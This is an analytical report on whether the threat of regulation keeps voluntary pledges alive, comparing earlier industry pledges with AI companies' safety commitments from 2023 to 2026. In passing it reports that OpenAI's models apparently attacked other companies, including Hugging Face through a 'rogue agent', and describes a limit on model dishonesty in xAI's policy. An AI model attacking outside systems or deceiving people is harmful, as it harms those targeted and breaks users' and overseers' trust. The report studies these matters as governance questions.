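Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said that the three employees it had fired had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI told NPR that the violations went beyond the outside investigation, and an internal memo said the company did not fire people for raising concerns (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's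 commitment to safety*, 2026). The public evidence does not settle who is right.

The firings could reduce safety staff's influence whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for them. The three former employees warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If employees come to believe that working with outside evaluators could get them fired, they will probably do less of it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had described a similar dispute in 2024, after sending OpenAI's board a memo about poor security. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, the company cited a leak when it fired him, but Aschenbrenner says he was told he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company gave an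 unrelated reason, which she called false.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Such a promise could protect future employees, but the request came four weeks after the three employees had lost their jobs.

### Competition, leadership and a few cases

Competition is the explanation employees give most often. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted Amodei to talk less about danger. Competition explains the shorter tests and the ignored warnings well, but not why OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, when competition was at least as intense as before.

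Some decisions depend on who leads the company. The struggle over Altman's dismissal probably helped to end OpenAI's Superalignment team, regardless of what legislators were doing. Employees told the Times that Brockman and the head of information security made many of OpenAI's daily security decisions, with little involvement from Altman. When one or two executives decide how much to spend on precautions, replacing one of them could affect those precautions more than a bill in Congress would.

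The record therefore offers little evidence that safety teams gain standing whenever regulation looks likely. The strongest gains at OpenAI came after its models had attacked other companies, and the best-known loss came when regulatory pressure was high. The threat of regulation could still have helped safety teams without outweighing other factors. For example, OpenAI might have dissolved Superalignment sooner if nobody had been discussing regulation.

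There are too few cases to say much more. If regulation looked likely half the time and OpenAI closed safety teams at random, three closures would all fall when it looked unlikely one time in eight. Even a perfect match with the hypothesis would therefore have been weak evidence. In fact, one closure came when regulatory pressure was strong, one just after a veto and one when federal pressure was low. The cases are also unrepresentative, because OpenAI's former employees have talked to reporters far more than xAI's have.

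A better test would need several companies to publish how much computing power they give to safety research, how many objections staff raise, and what executives do about them. Researchers could then check whether the companies a bill would have covered changed more after it failed than other companies did.

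## What happened to other industries' pledges when the threat passed

Some industries made pledges under threat of regulation decades ago, so they have had far longer than AI companies to keep or abandon them. Researchers have tracked several of these pledges using measurements of pollution, prices and salt in people's diets.

### One-off and yearly costs

The forestalling condition treats the cost of voluntary effort as a single sum. Over several years, it helps to separate what a firm has already spent from what it must go on spending. Let u be the yearly cost of continuing, d the amount by which continuing lowers the chance of a law that year, and L, as before, the cost of the law. A firm that cares only about the law continues while:

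u < d × L

Money the firm has already spent does not appear in this condition, because stopping would not bring it back.

Suppose a chemical company faces a law that would cost it $100 million. During a year of hearings, it buys $12 million of cleaner equipment and hires outside auditors for $3 million a year. The auditors lower the chance of a law from 12% to 7%, which is worth $5 million a year. After the hearings end, the chance is 1% without the auditors and 0.5% with them. They are now worth only $500,000 a year, so the company ends their contract. It probably keeps the new equipment, unless running it costs much more than running the old machinery.

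Staff, audits and forgone sales are yearly costs. A rebuilt factory, a new recipe or a completed training course is mostly a sunk cost. But equipment wears out and trained employees leave, and the company then has to decide whether to spend the money again. Most of an AI company's safety testing is closer to a yearly cost, because each new model needs new tests.

A company can openly withdraw from a pledge, quietly reword it to promise less, or leave the wording alone and fail to do what it says. If the pledge belongs to a whole industry, members can also leave until it covers hardly anyone. A company's choice probably depends on what outsiders can see, since an open withdrawal might prompt legislators to act again, while nobody may notice a missed audit. Audits also cost money every year, so companies are likely to stop checking compliance before they abandon the pledge.

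### Online privacy bodies after 2000

In the late 1990s, while the FTC and Congress were considering online privacy rules, American companies set up a series of bodies to show they could regulate themselves. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) traces what became of those bodies.

| Body | Started | Size or budget | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | 14 companies | Closed in 2001 |
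| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | More than 60 companies and associations | Little or no activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline privacy programme | 1998 | 244 companies by 2000 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | 12 companies | Two members by 2002, revived around 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Planned campaign of $30–40 million | Handed its work to others in 2002 |

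The Individual Reference Services Group represented companies that sold information for identifying or finding people. Its members promised to restrict the use of non-public information and to have their compliance reviewed every year. The FTC recommended that Congress give the group a chance to prove itself. When the group closed, it said that a new financial privacy law had made its rules unnecessary. But Congress had passed that law almost two years earlier, and it applied to financial institutions, which these companies were not. Gellman and Dixon cite contemporary reports that the members no longer felt threatened and did not want to keep paying for an expensive organisation.

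The Network Advertising Initiative lost members and weakened in other ways. It created a class of associate members who did not have to meet its standards in full, and by 2006 they outnumbered the regular members. Its rules required audits of members, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone carried them out. Public reporting of complaints shrank over several years and then stopped.

This is also the most useful of the five cases, because the regulatory pressure came back. When the FTC took up online advertising again around 2008, the initiative drafted new principles, asked for public comment for the first time and gained members. The dot-com crash put many internet advertising companies out of business after 2000, which may explain much of the fall in membership. The crash does not explain why the initiative revived just as the FTC's interest returned, although online advertising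 was also a much bigger business by then.

BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureaus, was the most demanding scheme, requiring members to accept outside verification and take part in a service for resolving customers' complaints. Gellman and Dixon suspect that these demands put companies off. If they are right, the continuing requirements made recruiting harder even while the threat of regulation was recent. BBBOnline still outlasted several less demanding schemes.

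Dixon runs the World Privacy Forum, which campaigns for stronger privacy protection. The report counts any body that disappeared as a failure, which would include one that closed because it had finished its work. None of these five seems to have finished, since online tracking kept growing.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a signal that the user did not want to be followed from site to site. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the main advertising trade groups, promised that its members would honour the signal. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, had already brought together advertisers, browser makers and campaigners to agree on what the signal should mean. These talks stalled later that year, according to EFF's *Do Not Track*, an account by a digital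 rights group that took part.

In 2013 the group rejected a draft that would have let advertisers keep collecting data much as they did under their existing opt-out scheme. The alliance then left the talks (AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits Do Not Track Group* printed its letter). Yahoo dropped the signal in 2014. The W3C gave up in January 2019 because too few companies planned to support the signal, and Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser a month later, according to the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020).

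These withdrawals were open, but a fading threat only partly explains them. The Obama administration still wanted a privacy law in 2013, although Congress showed little sign of passing one. The participants also could not agree. Pfeifle reported for the privacy professionals' association that Peter Swire, who had co-chaired the talks before leaving for a White House post, saw no path to a consensus that would include all the large groups.

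The cost of the promise had also risen. Microsoft decided to switch the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, so advertisers would receive it from people who had never asked for it. If an advertising company earns half as much from users who send the signal, it loses 5% of its revenue when 10% of users send it and 30% when 60% do. A company that was willing to lose 5% might break its promise rather than lose 30%, even if the threat of a law stayed the same. Many news sites also depended on advertising revenue, so advertisers were not alone in opposing a strict standard.

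### Salt in British food

Britain's salt programme, which began in 2003, relied on voluntary targets under close supervision. The Food Standards Agency published targets for 85 types of food in 2006, tracked the salt in products and tested urine samples to measure how much salt people ate. Between 2004 and 2011, salt levels fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*.

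After a change of government, responsibility for nutrition moved from the agency to the Department of Health. In 2011 the department launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership that gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?* reports that British salt experts complained that the change of government slowed the campaign for three years.

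Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, compared trends in salt intake before and after the deal. From 2003 to 2010, average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year for men and 0.12 grams for women. After 2011, it fell by 0.11 and 0.07 grams a year. Laverty and colleagues estimate that the slowdown caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer in England by 2018.

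These estimates assume that the earlier trend would have continued, which is doubtful because companies presumably made the easiest cuts first and salt also preserves food. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that progress had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food, and also questioned the link between salt and stomach cancer. Still, both rates dropped by over 40% around the time the supervision changed, and later figures are no better. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026) reports that average intake rose from 8.1 grams a day in 2011 to 8.4 grams in 2017–18, and that companies met only half of the 2017 targets for groceries.

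The companies do not seem to have put much of the salt back. Gressier, Sassi and Frost (2021), in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, compared food diaries from 2008–09 and 2016–17. The sodium in an average 100 grams of food and drink fell from 94.8 to 78.7 milligrams, and changed recipes accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. Less salty recipes removed 13.5 milligrams, while recipes that had become saltier added only 1.5. Diaries are a poor measure of the salt people add at the table, which may be one reason they show a fall while the urine tests show a rise.

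This is roughly what we would expect from the distinction between sunk and yearly costs. Once a company has paid to develop a less salty loaf and its customers are used to the taste, it has little to gain from going back. The next reduction needs new spending, and few shoppers would pay extra for a difference they can hardly taste. Héritier and Eckert likewise found that when governments supervised voluntary agreements weakly, performance depended on market incentives. The British case is weaker evidence about threats of legislation, because the government relaxed its own targets and monitoring at the same time.

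### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required all its members to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as working continually to reduce waste, but they did not say how much less a plant should pollute. Companies assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

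King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by how toxic they were, then compared them with what its size and type of production would predict. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that polluted more than expected. From 1990 to 1996 members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign that membership helped.

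Companies with a serious pollution problem might have joined the programme to get help, so simply comparing members with non-members could make it look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a company that joins because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey. That pressure should not directly affect emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana, so any difference there is more likely to come from the programme.

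Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so a member's plant was nearly four years behind similar non-member plants. The estimate depends on companies not passing cleaner methods from one plant to another, but large companies probably do so at least sometimes.

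King and Lenox suggest that membership could make things worse by making bad companies harder for outsiders to pick out, since every company follows the same code on paper. A company that has an accident can also point to its membership as evidence of care. They also found that non-members improved faster after the programme began, possibly because campaigners turned their attention to them.

Responsible Care was already failing to deliver before the danger passed, since its members did no better than other companies even in the programme's first years, when the industry's reputation was still poor. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and cleaner equipment tends to stay in place. But federal air pollution rules also required many plants to install such equipment. King and Lenox accept that members may have made more progress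 on the programme's other aims, such as reducing accidents to workers.

### Drug prices and the Clinton health plan

In 1990 the drug company Merck promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation. Other major companies followed only in 1992 and 1993, when health reform became likely and leaks suggested that President Bill Clinton's advisers were considering price controls. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) reports that nine companies had made the pledge by March 1993 and at least twelve more did so later that year.

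The companies' trade association also asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the limit with independent audits. The association said the arrangement would end if the Clinton plan became law, but didn't say what would happen if the plan failed. The department refused on antitrust grounds in October 1993.

Companies appear to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram examined the list prices of 106 of the best-selling drugs. Of the 162 list prices that changed between April and October 1993, 82 rose by almost exactly 4.2%. In no other six-month period from 1989 to 1996 were price changes so concentrated around one figure. Companies that sold more drugs for the elderly seemed more likely to choose 4.2%, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak. These companies were the most exposed to price controls, because the government could most easily have imposed them through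 Medicare, its insurance programme for older people.

The restraint was clearest in list prices, which the public could see. Wholesalers and hospitals negotiate discounts from the list price, and the prices they actually pay are usually confidential. In Ellison and Wolfram's data on antibiotics, the prices actually paid showed much less sign of a common limit.

Congress dropped the Clinton plan in September 1994. Holding prices down costs companies money every year, so the condition predicts that they would have stopped. The cluster at 4.2% disappeared and antibiotic price changes became more varied, but on average antibiotic prices fell slightly in every six-month period from late 1993 to spring 1996. Competition from generic drugs and tougher bargaining by health insurers could explain this, and antibiotics may not be typical. The episode is strong evidence that companies restrained their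 list prices under threat, but much weaker evidence about what they did afterwards.

Even temporary price restraint can have a lasting effect. If a company raises the price of a $100 drug by 4% instead of 10%, the next year's increase starts from $104 instead of $110. Patients keep some of that benefit until the company makes up the difference.

### Schemes that survived

A scheme can also outlast a threat if members have some other reason to stay. If s is what a firm gains each year from membership apart from avoiding a law, the firm continues while:

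u < d × L + s

The American video-game industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and proposed a government rating commission. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children, which made similar laws much less likely to survive in court, but the ratings continued. By then the main console makers required them, and most large shops would not stock an unrated game. A rating costs very little compared with developing a game, and a publisher that refused one would lose most of its sales. Here u is small and s is large, so the ratings can last even when d is close to zero. A rating also rarely stops a publisher from selling a game, whereas a safety test might delay the release of an AI model.

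Government involvement kept some of the privacy schemes going. The Safe Harbor Framework, which the Department of Commerce ran from 2000, gave American companies a legal way to receive personal data from Europe if they joined a list of companies declaring that they met certain standards. Companies had a commercial reason to stay on the list, but not necessarily to meet the standards. Gellman and Dixon describe three studies, published between 2001 and 2008, which found that many listed companies did not comply. The department did little to check compliance, though it added a notice that it could not guarantee the list's accuracy.

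Responsible Care has also survived, and its members must now accept outside audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but this is the association's own figure and does not compare members with other companies.

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. INPO has stronger sanctions than Responsible Care had in its early years. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down. Operators also have an interest in each other's safety because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and their insurers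 look at safety too.

INPO's inspections have survived despite their large yearly cost, but the commission has had the power to close a plant throughout. Their survival therefore doesn't show that demanding self-regulation can last without a threat. Nobody knows how thoroughly the operators would inspect one another without the commission.

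## AI companies' safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

AI companies made their first safety pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024, when new laws looked likely. By June 2026, four of the largest had weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous. All four signed a new set of pledges that September.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. According to the announcement, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks. They would protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and help outsiders report security flaws. They also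 promised to label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In its July announcement, the administration promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". Companies therefore could not expect to escape regulation by signing, though they might hope to influence the rules by showing which precautions were practical. They said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, which left open what they would do if none did.

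The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen organisations signed at first, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its list. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

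Keeping that last promise could require a company to give up its most valuable product. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach as long as it told the public why.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

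The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Their best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, overstates their performance because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and passed by default.

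A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company may have done the work without describing it publicly. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish security details. In other respects, the scoring was generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

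One indicator was whether a company empowered its trust-and-safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to act against malicious users. OpenAI failed this indicator despite having the highest total score, while Inflection passed with a total of 37%. A company's overall record on its pledges therefore seems to be a poor guide to the standing of its safety staff.

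The scores also do not measure whether the pledges changed what companies did. For example, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so without the pledges to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original signatories scored higher because the commitments were closer to how they already did business.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

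Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under this policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model crossed one of the policy's capability thresholds. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

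On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with version 3.0.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promise not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No such promise |
| Protection against theft by foreign states | Anthropic would need it for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
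| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Safety goals | Tied to the thresholds | A public roadmap of goals that are not binding |
| Reporting on risk | Mostly for each new model | An overall report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that worked better and cost about the same. Its risk reports require review by outside experts only in narrow circumstances, such as when a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant part of the report before publishing it.

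Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

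Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which governments had been slow to act on safety. Finally, it said that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

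### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the old policy had put pressure on Anthropic to judge its models safe, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff think there is a 50% chance that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If reporting that estimate would delay the release and cost the company $1 billion, executives would have a strong motive to ask for more tests, and staff might feel pressure to lower the estimate. Under the new policy, staff can report a 50% chance without stopping the release. This will probably make their reports more honest, but it also takes away their most powerful means of delaying a dangerous model.

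Karnofsky also thinks rigid commitments can direct effort to the wrong work. Anthropic based the old policy's highest requirements on what would make the risk low, with little regard for what the company could achieve. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and says he never saw a voluntary pause as the main purpose of such policies.

Karnofsky does credit the old policy with one clear success. Anthropic built stronger defences against people trying to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which he believes it would not have done without something like the policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave the people coordinating it a company goal to cite. Karnofsky advised on that work, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, his account is among the more direct evidence that a voluntary pledge can give safety advocates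 inside a company more influence, and it suggests that this pledge helped because it set a specific requirement.

### Two replies to Anthropic

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken its promises but was right to admit it. He thinks openly dropping a commitment is better than quietly violating it later or rewriting it just before a release, but also that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Anthropic employees who had told critics that the policy clearly committed the company to pausing. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, accepted that the company and its staff had made the old commitments sound firmer than they were, and that this had played some part in recruitment.

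The old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Mowshowitz argues that the new policy differs because Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else. He also points out that public anger was the only penalty for breaking the old promise. A company that describes its plans as goals has less to fear from that anger, so he treats the new policy as a statement of intent.

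Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and they think an honest account of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. They also value the risk reports, especially for models the company uses only internally. They worry most that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, and suggest that it could have committed to a minimum number of staff or required its board to approve the release of highly capable models.

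Both replies object to Anthropic's political argument on the same ground: if only regulation can make every company take the necessary precautions, Anthropic should be campaigning for it much harder. Williams and Freund accept that the company has taken some steps, and that the political climate makes campaigning difficult.

### A fading threat or competition

Anthropic said it had hoped for government action, because a law would make its competitors take the same precautions. This argument is almost the opposite of trying to forestall legislation, although Anthropic's mention of the political climate might make the case look like another pledge that a company dropped once the danger of legislation had passed.

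Suppose a company that holds back loses $500 million a year in business to less careful rivals, until a law makes them hold back too. If the company expects that law in one year, it expects its promise to cost $500 million. If it expects the law in five years, the expected cost is $2.5 billion. When the law becomes less likely, restraint therefore becomes more expensive for a company that wants the law and less useful to a company that fears it.

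Competition still seems to have mattered more than the fading threat of regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky denied that a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted the revision, and said the main reason was the old policy's faulty design. Even a revived threat of legislation would not have solved Anthropic's problem, since only a law in force would restrain its competitors.

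The timing does not settle the question. Thomas recalled that many Anthropic staff could see early discussions of a similar policy by January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office and four months after Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047. That is consistent with a fading threat of regulation, but Karnofsky also joined Anthropic full-time that month to work on the policy. Nor had the threat disappeared everywhere, since California, New York and the European Union had adopted rules on safety frameworks by February 2026. Anthropic addresses those rules in a separate compliance document.

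Like companies in other industries, Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped promises to build much more expensive ones. It still limited the release of Mythos less than two months after adopting the weaker policy. A company can evidently hold back a model without having promised to, although limiting a release costs much less than halting development.

### Pause promises at other companies

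The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

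The panel was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for regulation. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the grading penalised developers who let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pause promises depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

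The index also suggests that safety staff at the leading companies have limited formal power. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

Some companies had neither kept nor withdrawn the promises they made in Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed in May 2024. By June 2026, Z.ai had published no safety framework, and the index still recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

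xAI had thresholds, but the index calls them "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to a decision about release. Its limit on dishonesty was also very loose. In August 2025 xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered dishonestly less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they appear to believe. A model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would have passed.

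In 2024 Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies. They were largely right about promises to pause, but the leading companies have kept the policy documents. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A company can easily meet a legal duty to publish a framework, but it could lose its lead over rivals if it paused.

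### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump announced a voluntary accord formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first companies to sign safety pledges in 2023, did not.

The four points of the accord mainly concern how each company oversees itself:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
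- an internal team with enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board to review progress

The White House agreement is the first of these agreements to put the internal safety team at its centre. The Seoul commitments obliged companies to hold back a dangerous model, but none of the four points in this agreement does, as Duball describes them in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no penalty for breaking it.

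The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

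These deadlines partly address Wang and colleagues' criticism that the 2023 commitments were vague and had no mechanism for checking progress. Outsiders should be able to tell in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor saw anything important or how large the internal team is. A company could meet every deadline through symbolic compliance alone.

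Supporters argue that the accord let the companies act while Congress was deadlocked. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said developers were "moving together as one" and saw no conflict between safety and innovation. Anthropic had said it could not solve the problem of losing ground to rivals on its own, but if six rivals take the same precautions at the same time, none falls behind the others. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, is more cautious. It calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it left some questions unanswered.

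Trump argued for self-policing on different grounds, saying that the models are so complex that outsiders struggle to examine them. If so, that complexity would also make the external auditors' work difficult.

Critics think the accord is too weak. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The race is the hardest part of this criticism to answer, because without penalties, a company that does less than the other five still gains time on them, and they may never find out.

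The Senate talks had stalled, so fear of an immediate federal law explains little of the companies' willingness to sign. They still had reason to worry about regulation, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the public and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Even a weak threat could justify a monitoring team and an auditor, which cost very little compared with a pause.

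Companies will also sign general promises when the person asking has no power to regulate them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the developers that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The negotiations began after King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting in Scotland, and a foundation that runs conferences drafted the text. Unlike British ministers, who could propose a law on AI, the King could offer the companies little except good publicity.

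## Courts, insurers, investors and foreign regulators as sources of pressure

AI companies can face financial pressure even without a new American law. Courts can award damages, insurers can refuse cover, investors can sell their shares and foreign governments can impose fines.

In *Governance without a state*, Börzel and Risse (2010) ask whether anything can replace the threat of state intervention, or "shadow of hierarchy", where political institutions are too weak to adopt and enforce binding rules. They argue that researchers had overlooked "functional equivalents", other pressures with the same effect. In an earlier version, *Governance Without Government*, Börzel and Risse (2009) name the shadows of anarchy, the market and community. For example, a mining company might help keep order in a lawless district because disorder would close its mine, because foreign customers would object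 if it did nothing, or because local people expect it to help.

The comparison is loose because the United States is a strong state that has not passed a federal law on AI safety. The term "equivalent" also overstates how independent the alternatives are from the state. Courts apply laws that legislators wrote, and companies warn investors about risks partly because securities law requires it. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, later cautioned that a state contributes more to governance than just the threat of regulation.

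| Source of pressure | What a company could lose | How fast | Staff who gain an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and enforcers of existing law | Damages, fines, control over how it tests models | Months to file, often years to decide | Lawyers, and safety staff with written warnings |
| Insurers | Cover, or a lower premium | Usually at each yearly renewal | Staff who can document the risks |
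| Investors | Share price, future funding | Within hours of bad news | Finance staff, and whoever can prevent bad news |
| Foreign regulators | Fines, access to a market | Fixed deadlines, then long investigations | Compliance and testing staff |

### Lawsuits and investigations

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts and seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and the profits from the alleged wrongdoing. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. It had already opened a criminal investigation in April, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Several other states sued in October. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical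 advice and steered people towards harmful decisions, according to Farrell's *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (2026).

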